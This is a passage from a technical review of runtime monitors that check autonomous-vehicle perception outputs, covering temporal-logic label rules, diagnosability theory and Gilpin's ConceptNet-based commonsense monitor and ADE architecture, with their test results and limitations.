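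Hekmatnejad and colleagues set a stricter requirement, under which a classified object may not return to class 0. Suppose a monitor had applied it at Tempe, starting from the lidar detection 5.2 seconds before impact. The system labelled the object "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds, just within the one-second limit. The label would have violated the requirement when it went back to "other", about 3.8 seconds before impact and 70 metres away. This was 1.2 seconds before the clash between "vehicle" and "bicycle". For perception systems that can't meet this requirement, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest requiring the right class in four frames out of five.

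All these rules need reliable identity numbers, and an example from the same work shows how easily those go wrong. The researchers ran a detector called SqueezeDet on six frames, covering 0.2 seconds, from the public driving dataset KITTI, and assigned the identity numbers by hand. Object 2 is labeled cyclist, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist, pedestrian and cyclist, which breaks the requirement. But the listed coordinates suggest that the second "pedestrian" comes from a wrong identity number. In that frame, number 2 belongs to a box half as wide as before, almost exactly where object 3, a pedestrian, had been one frame earlier. The narrow box lies inside the cyclist's box, so it probably shows the rider alone. It looks as if the detector missed the cyclist in that frame and the rider got the cyclist's number.

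Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest matching objects by overlapping boxes when identity numbers are unreliable. That wouldn't help with the cyclist, because the rider's box also overlaps the cyclist's.

### Checking the formulas while driving

STPL's monitoring tool works on recordings. Some formulas in the full logic take impractically long to check, but a simpler fragment has checking time that grows only polynomially. The label formula above belongs to that fragment because it stores only one frame number at a time.

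*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents an online monitor, for use in a moving vehicle, that checks formulas in a logic closely related to STPL. The monitor receives one frame at a time and stores only as many frames as the formula needs. If a formula refers to future frames, the monitor can't give a verdict until they arrive, so rules about the past are more useful for braking.

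They connected PerceMon to an object detector, a tracker and the driving simulator CARLA, and monitored two rules. One requires an object's boxes in consecutive frames to overlap by more than 30%. The other requires any object that has a confidence above 0.8 and is away from the edges of the image to have been present in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7.

The presence rule is meant to catch flickering detections, but as written it catches them only when the object reappears. An object that disappears for good never violates the rule. The rule also wrongly flags a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, because the first detection is correct but appears in the middle of the image with no earlier detection before it. One of the simulated scenes included a similar case, in which a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly crossed the road.

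The checks ran fast enough for live video in these tests. Checking a frame took about 7 microseconds with an average of two objects, and about 0.6 milliseconds or less with ten objects. A camera that records 25 frames a second leaves 40 milliseconds between frames. But computing time rises exponentially with the number of objects that a formula compares at once, so rules about whole groups, such as a row of cones, could be much slower. Balakrishnan and colleagues report only computing times for these scenes, not how many detector errors the rules caught.

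### Formulas without labels

A formula about labels can use only the classes the detector provides. Two papers from May 2026 avoid this limit by applying temporal logic to learned representations of the camera image.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an image. Similar scenes tend to have embeddings that are close together. A formula tests whether the current embedding is within a certain distance of the embeddings of reference images, instead of testing whether C(a) = pedestrian.

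In their example, a robot arm must never grasp an object, and the reference images show the object not grasped. Over four time steps, the distances to the nearest reference are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The threshold is 0.409, so "not grasped" holds for the first three steps and fails at the fourth, when the arm has grasped the object. "Always not grasped" is therefore false. The margin below the threshold shrinks from 0.082 to 0.035 to 0.006 before the failure, which shows the violation approaching in a way that a plain true or false would not.

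Choosing the threshold requires examples with known answers. In a simple navigation task, the setting with the best overall balance found 83% of the moments when the robot was at its goal, and 87% of its detections were correct. A more cautious setting found 93% of those moments, but only 79% of its detections were correct. On recordings of real robot arms, the method had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a small vision-language model.

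None of these tests involved driving or checked a detector's labels. In principle, a monitor could compare the image inside a "pedestrian" box with reference images of pedestrians, but it would then depend on a second neural network with its own errors. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that people can't yet fully interpret the embedding conditions. That is a serious drawback for a reasonableness monitor, which is supposed to give a reason and not just a distance such as 0.427.

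Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, keep the physical quantities. Their network uses camera images to estimate the margin by which a situation satisfies or breaks a rule, such as one about distance or clearance. They then subtract a safety allowance based on the network's errors in held-out recordings, which gives a lower bound on the margin that holds with a chosen probability. A single calibration covers a family of formulas.

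They compare a network that estimates only the current values, while the monitor stores earlier ones, with a network that directly estimates scores for statements such as "safe throughout the last K steps". In a pedestrian-crossing benchmark, the first design gave tighter bounds over short periods, and the second gave bounds up to four times tighter over long ones. Both met the guarantee on real driving data from Waymo. But the guarantee assumes that new drives are statistically similar to the calibration drives, which may not be true of unfamiliar scenes, where the detector is also most likely to be wrong.

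### Errors that no output check can see

Suppose a perception module reports "bicycle, 1.9 metres long, 20 kilometres an hour, with a rider" twice, once for a bicycle and once for a small motorcycle. A monitor that reads only this report has the same input both times, so it must give the same verdict. It either passes both reports and misses an error, or flags both and raises a false alarm.

This holds for any definition of implausibility and any amount of commonsense knowledge. A probability monitor can at best estimate how often reports of this kind are wrong. No monitor can detect the error until the two reports differ, which may happen with more time, for example if the "bicycle" accelerates to 80 kilometres an hour. Gilpin raises the same difficulty with automatic image captions, which often describe a reasonable scene that isn't the one in the picture.

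When the detector misses an object, as with the smoke in the Zoox incident, the monitor has no report to judge. Formulas that begin "for every object in the frame" are automatically true of a frame with no detected objects. Hekmatnejad and colleagues explicitly assume, for many of their formulas, that the detector always detects objects. A temporal rule can at best flag that a previously detected object has vanished.

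### What a second source adds

The solution is to compare the output with something else. Antonante and colleagues do this with pairs of detectors, such as camera and lidar. They match the objects in the area that both sensors cover, then run three tests. The classification test fails if two matched objects have different classes, the position test if they are more than 2.5 metres apart, and the detection test if one sensor reports more objects than the other. The detection test can reveal an object that the camera missed if the lidar found it.

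A failed comparison between two detectors shows that at least one is wrong (or that the test is), but not which. The theory of diagnosability describes when the culprit can be found. A system is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify the faulty parts correctly, as long as no more than κ are faulty. The idea comes from work on computers with several processors that check one another, and *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* applied it to vehicles. A necessary condition is

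n ≥ 2κ + 1

where n is the number of parts. Identifying one faulty detector takes at least three. If the camera disagrees with both lidar and radar, and those two agree, the camera is the only single culprit that fits. This is little more than a majority vote, and it fails if lidar and radar are wrong in the same way.

A system needs enough parts, and its tests must also connect them well. For example, five modules might form a ring in which each tests only the next. The condition on the number of parts would allow for two faults, but two different faulty pairs can produce identical test results, so the ring can reliably identify only one fault.

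A commonsense constraint is one more test in this scheme. Suppose an object labelled "pedestrian" has a bounding box four metres long and fails a size rule. Either the label or the box is wrong. If the lidar independently gives the same length, the label is more likely to be wrong, and if it gives half a metre, the box is. The second source therefore helps locate the error, and a planner can use that information.

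But the scheme also shows that passing a commonsense test is only weak evidence that a label is correct. The guarantees above assume that a test fails whenever exactly one of the things it checks is faulty. A size rule doesn't meet that assumption, because a motorcycle labelled "bicycle" passes. Antonante and colleagues have a category for tests whose result is reliable only if nothing is faulty, and say that such tests are the easiest to build. A commonsense test can fall short of even that category, because a mailbox in a hurricane fails even though nothing is faulty.

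They describe tests that err in both directions with probabilities, giving each fault a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. The monitor in the earlier example of 10,000 labels has a recall of 50% and a precision of 45%. Suppose a second check has the same rates but independent errors, and the system acts only when both checks flag a label. Both flag 80 wrong labels and about 4 correct ones, which raises precision to 95% but halves recall to 25%. Acting when either check flags a label raises recall to 75% but lowers precision to about 39%.

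The gain depends on independent errors. If two classifiers have learned from similar data, both may give the same wrong label, and comparing them will not reveal the mistake. A lidar is less likely than a second camera to share a camera's errors, which is why it exposed the poster of a car in the German parking lot.

Later views of the same object from the same sensor can serve as a further source. Antonante and colleagues prove that combining the tests from several moments never makes a system less diagnosable than it is at its least diagnosable moment, and may make it more so. How much this helps in practice depends on how long errors last, and most of the wrong labels in the Lyft data lasted more than a moment.

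## A commonsense monitor tested on hand-written descriptions

Between 2018 and 2020, Gilpin built a monitor that roughly follows the no-support definition and tested it on sentences she had written herself. Its input is a short English description of a scene, such as "a mailbox crosses the street", rather than a perception module's list of objects. It labels the description reasonable or unreasonable and gives an explanation of a sentence or two.

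### Why the monitor sorts verbs

The first version relied on ConceptNet alone. According to ConceptNet's *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, the network grew out of a crowdsourcing project that began at the MIT Media Lab in 1999, and now also draws on expert-made resources and word games. In an example from the slides of Gilpin's *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving*, ConceptNet supplied the premises that a mailbox is heavy, doesn't move and is found near streets, and the monitor correctly rejected a mailbox crossing the street.

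The monitor also rejected "a penguin eats food". It classified food as an animal that lives in the refrigerator, and inferred that a penguin, which lives in Antarctica, could not be in the same place. The refrigerator is the first location listed in ConceptNet's entry *en food*. In the talk accompanying the slides, *Software Governance and Automobiles*, Gilpin said the mistake came from using the wrong constraint. The monitor had tested whether the eater and the food are usually found close together, which has little bearing on whether one can eat the other.

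Her remedy was to identify the kind of act first. Roger Schank's theory of conceptual dependency, from 1972, reduces verbs to a few basic acts called conceptual primitives, each with its own conditions. For INGEST, the monitor checks whether the actor can take things in and whether the object can be taken in. The penguin passes these checks even if food still counts as an animal, because animals can be eaten too.

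### From a sentence to a verdict

To judge "a mailbox crosses the street", the monitor first splits the sentence into an actor ("a mailbox"), a verb ("crosses") and an object ("the street"). It uses a standard language tool to tag each word's part of speech and a pattern to group the tagged words. In the printed code, the pattern for a noun phrase covers singular nouns, names and pronouns but not plurals, so the monitor could miss the actor in "two mailboxes cross the street".

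Next, the monitor reduces the verb to its base form, "cross", and searches ConceptNet for chains of IsA links from it to a set of anchor words. Each anchor word represents a primitive, and the monitor picks the primitive whose anchor it can reach in the fewest links. Gilpin used only the six physical primitives of the 11 in Schank's theory, because image descriptions contain physical actions. She merged two of the six, changing place and moving a part of the body, because she could not find ConceptNet anchors that distinguished them.

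| Primitive | Meaning | Anchor words |
|---|---|---|
| MOVE | a thing changes place or moves part of itself | move, action, go |
| PROPEL | a thing strikes another or applies a force to it | propel, hit |
| GRASP | a thing takes hold of another or attaches to it | grasp, grab |
| INGEST | a thing goes from outside another thing to inside it | eat, drink, ingest |
| EXPEL | a thing goes from inside another thing to outside it | expel |

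The verb "cross" leads to MOVE. Other verbs may also lead there but fit it less well, because "action" is a very broad anchor and none of the five primitives covers standing still, even though cones, signs and mailboxes are nearly always stationary. If the shortest path from "block" leads to "action", the monitor will treat "a sign blocks the sidewalk" as meaning that the sign is moving, and flag it.

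The monitor then uses ConceptNet to sort the actor and the object into broad categories, and checks whether each category can fill its role. These are the main entries in Gilpin's table of roles:

| Category | Acts it can perform | Acts it can undergo |
|---|---|---|
| Person | all five | GRASP, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Animal | all five | GRASP, INGEST, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Vehicle | all five | MOVE, PROPEL |
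| Plant | none | GRASP, INGEST, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Object | GRASP | GRASP, INGEST, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Weather | PROPEL | none |

A mailbox is an object, and objects cannot perform MOVE, so the monitor flags the sentence with the explanation that a mailbox "cannot move on its own". Vehicles can perform MOVE because Gilpin assumes that a person controls them. The table allows nothing to undergo EXPEL, so "a truck expels smoke" would always fail, which looks like a mistake.

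In the code in the thesis's appendix, the monitor chooses a category by first checking whether the category's name occurs in the phrase itself, so it classes "an unknown object" as an object without any search. Otherwise it looks for an IsA link to a category. If the word has IsA links but none to a category, the code assigns a default, apparently "object". An unfamiliar delivery robot is therefore classed as an object, which can't cross the street under the monitor's rules. The default rarely rules out a description when it is applied to the thing acted on, because the rules let an object undergo almost anything.

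Adding "in a hurricane" changes the verdict to reasonable, because the parser stores the phrase as context and the monitor then replaces MOVE with PROPEL. Under Gilpin's table, a mailbox can satisfy PROPEL only as the thing propelled, so the hurricane must become the actor and the mailbox the object. This check ignores weight, so it would also accept a wall moving in a hurricane.

A list of detected objects contains no evidence of a hurricane, so Gilpin describes in her slides, as future work, a system that would combine a weather sensor's report with the facts about mailboxes.

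### Facts as triples, rules in AIR

The first monitors were specific to scene descriptions. *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines* (Gilpin and Kagal, 2019) describes a later version that keeps the facts and rules separate from the program, so engineers can replace them for another task.

This version stores facts in RDF, a web standard for describing data, as triples, each made of a subject, a relation and a value. For "a wall crossing the street", the triples record that the act is a MOVE, its verb is "cross", its actor has the phrase "a wall" and its object has the phrase "the street". Gilpin notes the drawback that a triple cannot refer to another triple. A designer who wants to record when an object was a bicycle, or which sensor reported it, needs an extra index.

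The rules are written in AIR, a language whose reasoning program records which rules led to each conclusion. Each rule includes a short description, such as "Pedestrian detected", and the monitor combines the descriptions of the rules it used into an explanation. The explanation therefore reflects the steps that led to the verdict, whereas one written afterwards by a separate program might not.

The rules for scene descriptions come from Schank's primitives. Gilpin also applied the framework to driving plans, using acts such as "yield" and "stop" and rules from the Massachusetts driver's manual. A script produced 221 rules by picking out sentences containing words such as "if" and "because", and she cut these to 90.

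Turning a sensible sentence into a correct rule takes care. Under the rule in the thesis's appendix, a car violates the safe-driving policy if a pedestrian is in its path. The main chapter swaps the two outcomes, so the car complies only if a pedestrian is in its path. This is presumably a printing error, but a monitor running the swapped rule would give wrong answers that appeared certain and well documented. Even the correct version does not account for what the car is doing, so other rules have to distinguish a car that waits from one that drives on.

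### The hundred sentences

Gilpin had no deployed system to test, so she wrote 100 descriptions based on use cases from interviews with potential customers. She labelled half reasonable and half unreasonable. The descriptions are short and simple, with an average length of 4.47 words and a total vocabulary of 57 words, including 14 verbs and 35 nouns, according to her defence slides. Only 23 contain a prepositional phrase, so at most 23 could test the mechanism that handles the hurricane example.

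The monitor judged 82 of the 100 correctly. Gilpin traced the 18 errors to two causes:

| Error | Parser | ConceptNet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable description flagged | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Unreasonable description passed | 2 | 6 | 8 |

If the thesis's table counts only errors and treats Gilpin's labels as correct, which is consistent with the total of 18, the false-alarm rate is 10 out of 50 (20%) and the miss rate is 8 out of 50 (16%). These terms mean something slightly different here than they do for a detector's labels, because the sentences have no accompanying pictures and so can be judged reasonable or unreasonable but not true or false.

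Both rates are rough. Treating the 50 reasonable and 50 unreasonable sentences as random samples gives 95% confidence intervals of about 11% to 33% for the false-alarm rate and 8% to 29% for the miss rate. But the sentences were not randomly sampled, and they share words. The 100 sentences use 35 nouns, so each noun appears at least about three times on average, and a single bad link for one noun could cause several of the 14 ConceptNet errors.

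A person wrote these short sentences to be clearly reasonable or clearly unreasonable, and the parser handled nearly all of them. Most of the errors came from the store of commonsense knowledge, the part that is supposed to make the monitor useful.

### How a hamburger crossed the street

The hamburger that ConceptNet linked to animals shows how this happens. Written out in full, the monitor's steps were:

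1. A hamburger is a food, according to ConceptNet.
2. Food is an animal, also according to ConceptNet.
3. Therefore a hamburger is an animal.
4. An animal can perform MOVE.
5. Therefore a hamburger can cross the street.

Every inference follows from the statements before it, but the second statement is false. Gilpin calls the reasoning sound and the verdict wrong. In standard logical terms, the reasoning is valid but unsound, because a sound argument also needs true premises.

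The same false statement contributed to a false alarm in the penguin failure and causes a miss here. Adding primitives improved the monitor's rule for eating but didn't correct its information about food, so the error could still affect any rule that treats animals differently from objects.

The link may have come from someone thinking of particular foods. ConceptNet lists chicken and fish, which are both animals, among the terms related to food. An IsA link can't be restricted to some foods, so the monitor applies it to all food, including hamburgers.

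Separating the meanings of a word would not solve this problem, because the false link is one step further up, between "food" and "animal". ConceptNet has an entry for the sandwich alone, *en hamburger (n, food)*, which would distinguish it only from a resident of Hamburg, who can plausibly cross the street.

A stricter search might help. At one point in the thesis, Gilpin requires a direct link between a word and its category. This requirement would have excluded the two-link path from "hamburger" to "animal", but it would also exclude correct paths through an intermediate concept and so cause more false alarms.

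A longer path is more likely to contain a false link. If 95% of links were true and their errors were independent, about 90% of two-link paths and 81% of four-link paths would contain only true links. Choosing the shortest path limits this problem, but it still selects a short path with a false link over a longer path without one. *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality* (Zhou, Schockaert and Shah, 2019) finds that many ConceptNet paths are uninformative and noisy, and uses people's judgements of how natural a path is to predict its quality. A monitor could use such a score to choose among paths, though a natural-sounding path may still be false. Language models have since become another source of commonsense knowledge.

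The error is easy to find in the monitor's explanation, where the stated reason is that a hamburger is an animal that can move on its own. An engineer who reads this will know what to correct, but while the car is driving, nobody will be reading explanations of labels that passed.

### If one label in a thousand is implausible

Half of Gilpin's descriptions are unreasonable, while a working detector should produce implausible labels only rarely, so the monitor's precision would be far lower in a car. Let p be the share of labels that are implausible, r the share of those that the monitor flags, and f the share of plausible labels that it flags. Then:

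share of flags that are right = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

In Gilpin's test, the monitor flagged 84% of implausible descriptions (r = 0.84) and 20% of plausible ones (f = 0.20). If both rates stayed the same and one label in 1,000 were implausible, 100,000 labels would include 100 implausible ones. The monitor would flag 84 of those, along with 19,980 of the 99,900 plausible labels. About 0.4% of its 20,064 flags would be correct.

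| Share of labels that are implausible | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 81% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the small sample. Even if the false-alarm rate were 11%, the bottom of the confidence interval, fewer than 1% of flags would be right at a base rate of one in 1,000. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.08%. A perfect score on 50 reasonable sentences could not establish a rate that low, because a tester would need around 3,600 independent plausible cases without a false alarm to be 95% confident of it.

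The 20% may not carry over to a car, because a detector has a small, fixed set of labels. Autoware has twelve, which with five primitives gives only 60 combinations of actor and act. An engineer could check them all by hand and remove the bad links before deployment, which could make the false-alarm rate from ConceptNet errors much lower than in Gilpin's test. But that engineer would in effect have written the table, and would no longer need ConceptNet for these labels. ConceptNet's advantage is in handling words that nobody has checked, and the test's error rates are more relevant to those.

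If nobody checks the links, a small vocabulary makes errors more repetitive. A missing link for "bicycle" would cause the monitor to flag every moving bicycle in every frame, so waiting for a second or third flag would not help.

### Driving plans and the crowd workers

The driving-plan test has 24 cases, covering every combination of traffic light (red, yellow, green or none), action (move forward, turn or stop) and pedestrian (present or absent). The monitor judged all 24 correctly. Gilpin finds this unsurprising because there are so few rules and combinations, and thinks accuracy may fall once the rules become more complex.

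A perfect score on these cases shows that the rules produce the answers their author intended, but not that they cover real traffic. The cases contain no speeds or distances, for example. In one explanation, the monitor rejects driving through a yellow light because yellow means "stop if safe", which it treats as inconsistent with going. But a car about to enter the intersection at 45 mph may not be able to stop safely, in which case the same rule supports going.

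These cases also test the car's plan rather than its perception. The light's colour and the pedestrian's presence are assumed to be known, so a mislabelled traffic light would lead the monitor to approve the wrong plan.

To evaluate the explanations, Gilpin recruited 100 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker rated 40 explanations from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). Half of the explanations were about driving plans and half were about scene descriptions, and each half was evenly split between verdicts of reasonable and unreasonable.

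The average rating was 3.94, and each of the four groups averaged above 3.5. The workers rated explanations of reasonable verdicts slightly higher than those of unreasonable ones, and scene descriptions slightly higher than driving plans, but neither difference was statistically significant. Gilpin suggests that people may know less about driving rules.

The study asked whether people find the explanations convincing, not whether the explanations are correct. Many people would probably accept the one about the yellow light because it is short and cites a real rule. A more demanding study would mix in explanations of wrong verdicts and measure how often the workers noticed. Gilpin reports no such comparison. Workers would easily catch the hamburger explanation, because its false premise is absurd, but they might miss a false premise about something less familiar.

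### Sentences that no detector produced

Gilpin wrote the test sentences, decided which were reasonable and designed the rules for judging them. The test's most important gap is that none of the sentences came from a perception system. The test can show that the monitor works as intended on the kinds of error Gilpin had in mind, but real detectors may make other kinds.

Known errors from public roads suggest that the monitor would miss some real mislabellings. Its main rule concerns which things can move, so it can catch a moving object labelled "mailbox" or "traffic cone", but not a label that confuses two things that both move. According to the table, "a pedestrian crosses the street" and "a vehicle crosses the street" are both reasonable, whatever is actually crossing. The Tempe labels "vehicle" and "bicycle" would also both pass, provided that ConceptNet links bicycles to vehicles, because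 the monitor judges one description at a time.

Using the monitor with a detector would also require a program to translate each report into a sentence. For example, the program would have to describe a box 1.7 metres tall moving at 1.2 metres per second as "a pedestrian crosses the street". That sentence omits the measurements the monitor would need to detect an implausible label, such as a pedestrian four metres long. The program would also need a rule for when sideways movement counts as crossing. If the measured speed of a parked car or traffic cone were slightly wrong, the program could say that the object crosses the street, even though its label is correct.

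Gilpin did not validate the monitor on sentences produced by image captioning systems. Those captions can be wrong yet still describe reasonable scenes, and their language is harder than that of the hand-written descriptions. The appendix includes one real caption, about a man who looks at his cellphone while standing next to a motorcycle, but neither looking nor standing is among the five primitives.

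*Reasonable Perception* (Gilpin, Zaman and colleagues, 2018) came a little closer to real perception by using descriptions from people in virtual-reality scenes. One person described a white table with a few books on it. The monitor accepted this description because books and tables are often found together, and tables can be made of materials that come in white. It would have accepted the same description for the same reasons even if the table in the scene had been black and bare.

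### Gilpin's own limits, and the case for a last check

Gilpin acknowledges most of these simplifications. She describes the scenes and driving context as simplified for demonstration, and expects that other applications may need someone to convert their data into triples by hand. She also notes that the two sources of knowledge are mismatched, because ConceptNet's entries are ordinary words and phrases, while Schank meant his primitives to represent concepts independently of any language.

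Gilpin was exploring GloVe as a way to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. GloVe represents words as lists of numbers, which lets one measure the distance between them. But this distance is a doubtful guide to plausibility. The words "mailbox" and "street" may be close because mailboxes and streets often appear together, but that doesn't make it plausible that a mailbox is crossing the street.

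She answers the wider criticism by saying that the monitor is only a final check for clearly unreasonable outputs. Gilpin and Kagal describe it as an addition that should slightly improve a working system without being invasive. On this view, it doesn't matter much that the monitor can't recognise a plausible error or misses 16% of the absurd sentences, since every absurd label it catches would otherwise have passed.

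That is a reasonable answer to the misses but not to the false alarms. A last check is useful even if it catches only some errors, but it must not raise flags when nothing is wrong. With 20 correctly labelled objects in view and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the monitor would flag about four of them at any moment. This might be tolerable in a log that engineers search after a drive, but not if each flag slowed the car. In Gilpin's full design, a flag goes to a component called the explanation synthesizer instead of directly controlling the brakes. The synthesizer weighs the flag against reports from the vehicle's other subsystems.

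## Controlled experiments with scrambled labels and simulated traffic

Gilpin calls the architecture around the explanation synthesizer Anomaly Detection through Explanations, or ADE. She tested it on a simulation of the Tempe crash and on recorded street scenes whose labels she had scrambled. A group at the University of Texas at Dallas later used simulated traffic to test a different design that uses the movements of other cars to identify a camera's errors. Experimenters who insert or provoke errors know where the errors are, so unlike crash investigators, they can count misses and false alarms.

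### How the synthesizer settles a disagreement

Gilpin modelled ADE on human committees, whose members can notice and correct one another's bad work. Her simplified car has a monitor on each of three subsystems: vision, lidar and vehicle control (brakes, steering and power).

Vision produces labels, lidar produces a cloud of points, and the controls produce a stream of numbers, so ADE first turns each output into a short description in a shared format. Each monitor then checks its own subsystem's description against commonsense rules, such as the rule that a fast-moving vehicle should not stop suddenly. The synthesizer receives each monitor's verdict and the reasons for it.

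If a monitor flags its subsystem as unreasonable, the synthesizer should give that subsystem less weight but not ignore it. Gilpin argues this from the Tempe case, where the vision system correctly detected an object in the road but gave it incompatible labels.

To decide which subsystem to trust, the synthesizer uses a list of priorities: passenger safety, the passenger's feeling of safety, comfort and efficiency, in that order. Gilpin implemented only the first. A passenger counts as safe if the vehicle keeps its speed and direction and avoids threatening objects. Gilpin, in *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, defines a threat in one line of Prolog, a logic programming language:

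`threat(S,O) :- moving(O,S,V), locatedNear(O,self,S), largeObj(O,S).`

Object O is a threat in state S if it is large, moving and near the vehicle. When one subsystem reports a threat and another subsystem's output is unreasonable, the synthesizer relies on the first and discounts the second.

This rule doesn't use the object's label, so it suits a case like Tempe, where none of the labels was right. But a truck stopped in the lane is not a threat under the rule, because it isn't moving, and a small child might not count as large. In ordinary traffic, every car in the next lane is large, moving and near, unless "near" means something like "in the vehicle's path". The rule sets no distances or sizes, so its false-alarm rate depends heavily on how an engineer defines "large" and "near".

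The condition about speed and direction is also awkward, since a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian breaks it.

### The Tempe crash in simulation

Gilpin and her colleagues recreated the crash in CARLA, the driving simulator that Balakrishnan and colleagues also used. CARLA could not simulate a person pushing a bicycle, so Gilpin manually added noise to the lidar data to make the detected object as long as a bicycle. She also set the vision labels by hand instead of running an image classifier. The team repeated the simulation three times to check that the results were consistent.

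Gilpin (2020), in *Identifying Multimodal Errors Through Explanations*, lists the description that each monitor received and the verdict it returned:

| Subsystem | Description | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | vehicle, bike, unknown object | unreasonable, because the labels have only their location in common |
| Lidar | moving object, 5 feet (1.5 metres) tall, in the top left quadrant | reasonable, and a large moving object to avoid |
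| Control | moving quickly and straight for the last ten seconds | reasonable |

The control monitor recommended proceeding, while the lidar monitor recommended avoiding the object. The synthesizer found that the lidar object met all three conditions for a threat, so it relied on the lidar and discounted the vision system. Its final advice was to "veer and slow down", with the explanation that the vehicle was travelling too fast to stop suddenly.

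This verdict follows almost directly from the inputs. Gilpin had entered the inconsistent labels herself, and the lidar description already included the object's motion, which Uber's software repeatedly lost. If ADE had relied on Uber's tracks, the threat rule would have failed for part of the approach.

The advice about braking is doubtful. Gilpin models the situation about 6 seconds before impact, when the SUV still had more than twice the distance it needed to stop. The explanation probably reflects the rule against sudden stops at high speed, which is reasonable in ordinary driving but resembles the thinking behind Uber's action suppression.

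The replay shows that the synthesizer can combine conflicting reports and give a readable reason for its choice. It doesn't show that ADE would have prevented the crash, because the team analysed the logs afterwards and no simulated car acted on the advice. The team also didn't replay ordinary drives to count false alarms.

### Half the objects scrambled

Gilpin's second test, which measured error rates, used the public driving dataset nuScenes. Such datasets were of little use unaltered because people had corrected their labels by hand, so she inserted mistakes. In each frame, her program gave a random half of the objects either a wrong label or a wrong size. It drew the wrong labels in proportion to their frequency in the dataset. It changed sizes by a random amount between zero and two standard deviations, because Gilpin thought that larger errors, such as a car 20 metres wide, would be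 too obvious.

She ran the test ten times on the 18,538 labelled objects in a small version of nuScenes and averaged the results. In the first configuration, ADE ran without the synthesizer and reported every error that a monitor found. In the second, it always preferred one arbitrarily chosen subsystem. In the third, it used the safety priority, which made threatening objects more likely to be classified as erroneous.

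| Configuration | Correct verdicts | False alarms, share of all objects | Misses, share of all objects | False alarms per clean object | Misses per scrambled object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% | 14.2% | 14.6% |
| One subsystem preferred | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 6.4% |
| Safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 9.6% | 3.4% |

The first three percentages in each row add up to 100%, so Gilpin's figures are shares of all objects. Only clean objects can cause false alarms, and half of the objects were clean, so the false-alarm rate per clean object is twice the reported figure. The miss rate per scrambled object is also twice the reported figure, for the same reason.

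With the safety priority, about 91% of ADE's flags were right. If only 3.2% of labels were wrong, as in the Tokyo system, the figure would fall to about 25%, even if the real errors were as easy to spot as the scrambled ones.

However, that estimate may be too pessimistic about false alarms. In one of Gilpin's examples, ADE accepts an unscrambled frame with 69 objects. If each clean object had an independent 9.6% chance of a false alarm, only about one such frame in a thousand would pass, so the false alarms probably cluster. This is possibly because ADE sometimes discounts everything on one side of the car after finding one bad label there, which would affect the clean neighbours of scrambled objects. This would happen less often on a road with few wrong labels.

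ADE missed only 3.4% of scrambled objects overall, which is also surprising, because correctly labelled objects vary in size and small size errors are therefore hard to detect. If heights in a class follow a normal distribution, a rule strict enough to flag 9.6% of correct objects would still miss about 70% of objects whose recorded height had increased by a random amount between zero and two standard deviations. Either size errors were a small part of the mix, or ADE used more evidence than a range for one dimension. Gilpin doesn't give separate results for size and label errors.

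She writes that misses and false alarms would both approach zero with size errors well above two standard deviations. The score therefore depends a good deal on how large an error the tester inserts.

It is also unclear why the safety priority worked so well. Flagging threatening objects more readily should reduce misses but raise false alarms, yet false alarms fell by a third compared with no synthesizer. Separate results for threatening and harmless objects would help explain this. They also matter for safety, because the 3.4% of errors that the monitor misses could involve mostly distant barriers or mostly pedestrians.

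### A pedestrian relabelled as a traffic cone

One of Gilpin's examples is an adult standing to the right of the car, apparently the 1.64-metre pedestrian from her slides. When her program changes the label to "traffic cone" but keeps the bounding box, ADE flags the cone as too tall.

*Real-Aug* (2023), a paper on training lidar detectors, reports that the average cone in nuScenes is 1.07 metres tall and the average pedestrian 1.77 metres. The box is about 53% taller than an average cone, so a size rule can reject the cone label without camera data. However, a rule based on height alone would accept a cone label for a child 1.1 metres tall.

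A real detector could plausibly make this mistake. Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* that the lidar detector CenterPoint groups pedestrians with traffic cones because both are tall and thin. The adult in this example returned only five lidar points, so a detector would have little information beyond that shape.

ADE's response to the flag is more worrying. After it rejects the cone, its explanation includes a statement that it is ignoring objects detected to the right, where the person is standing. This conflicts with Gilpin's principle that the synthesizer should discount an unreasonable subsystem but still use the fact that it detected something. The threat rule could restore the person's importance, but only if the lidar detects that the person is moving, near and large, so it wouldn't cover someone waiting at the kerb.

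In the same frame, Gilpin's program relabels a car as a pedestrian. ADE correctly flags the "pedestrian" as too wide and too deep. It also flags it as too far away to be close to a street, although it had described the car in the same position as somewhat close when the label was right. The verdict is right, but an engineer who read the explanation might also look for an error in the position.

### Random swaps and real confusions

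Both examples involve labels for objects of very different sizes, and random swapping produces many such pairs. With the class frequencies in *Real-Aug*, a scrambled pedestrian would become a car 53% of the time, a barrier 17%, and a bicycle only about 1%. These frequencies come from the full dataset, so they only approximate those in Gilpin's smaller sample.

The next table compares some easy swaps with harder ones. Sizes are average length × width × height in metres, and the last column gives the chance that randomly swapping the true object's label would produce the label shown.

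| True object | Size | Wrong label | Usual size for that label | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.73 × 0.67 × 1.77 | car | 4.63 × 1.95 × 1.73 | 53% |
| Pedestrian | 0.73 × 0.67 × 1.77 | traffic cone | 0.42 × 0.41 × 1.07 | 10% |
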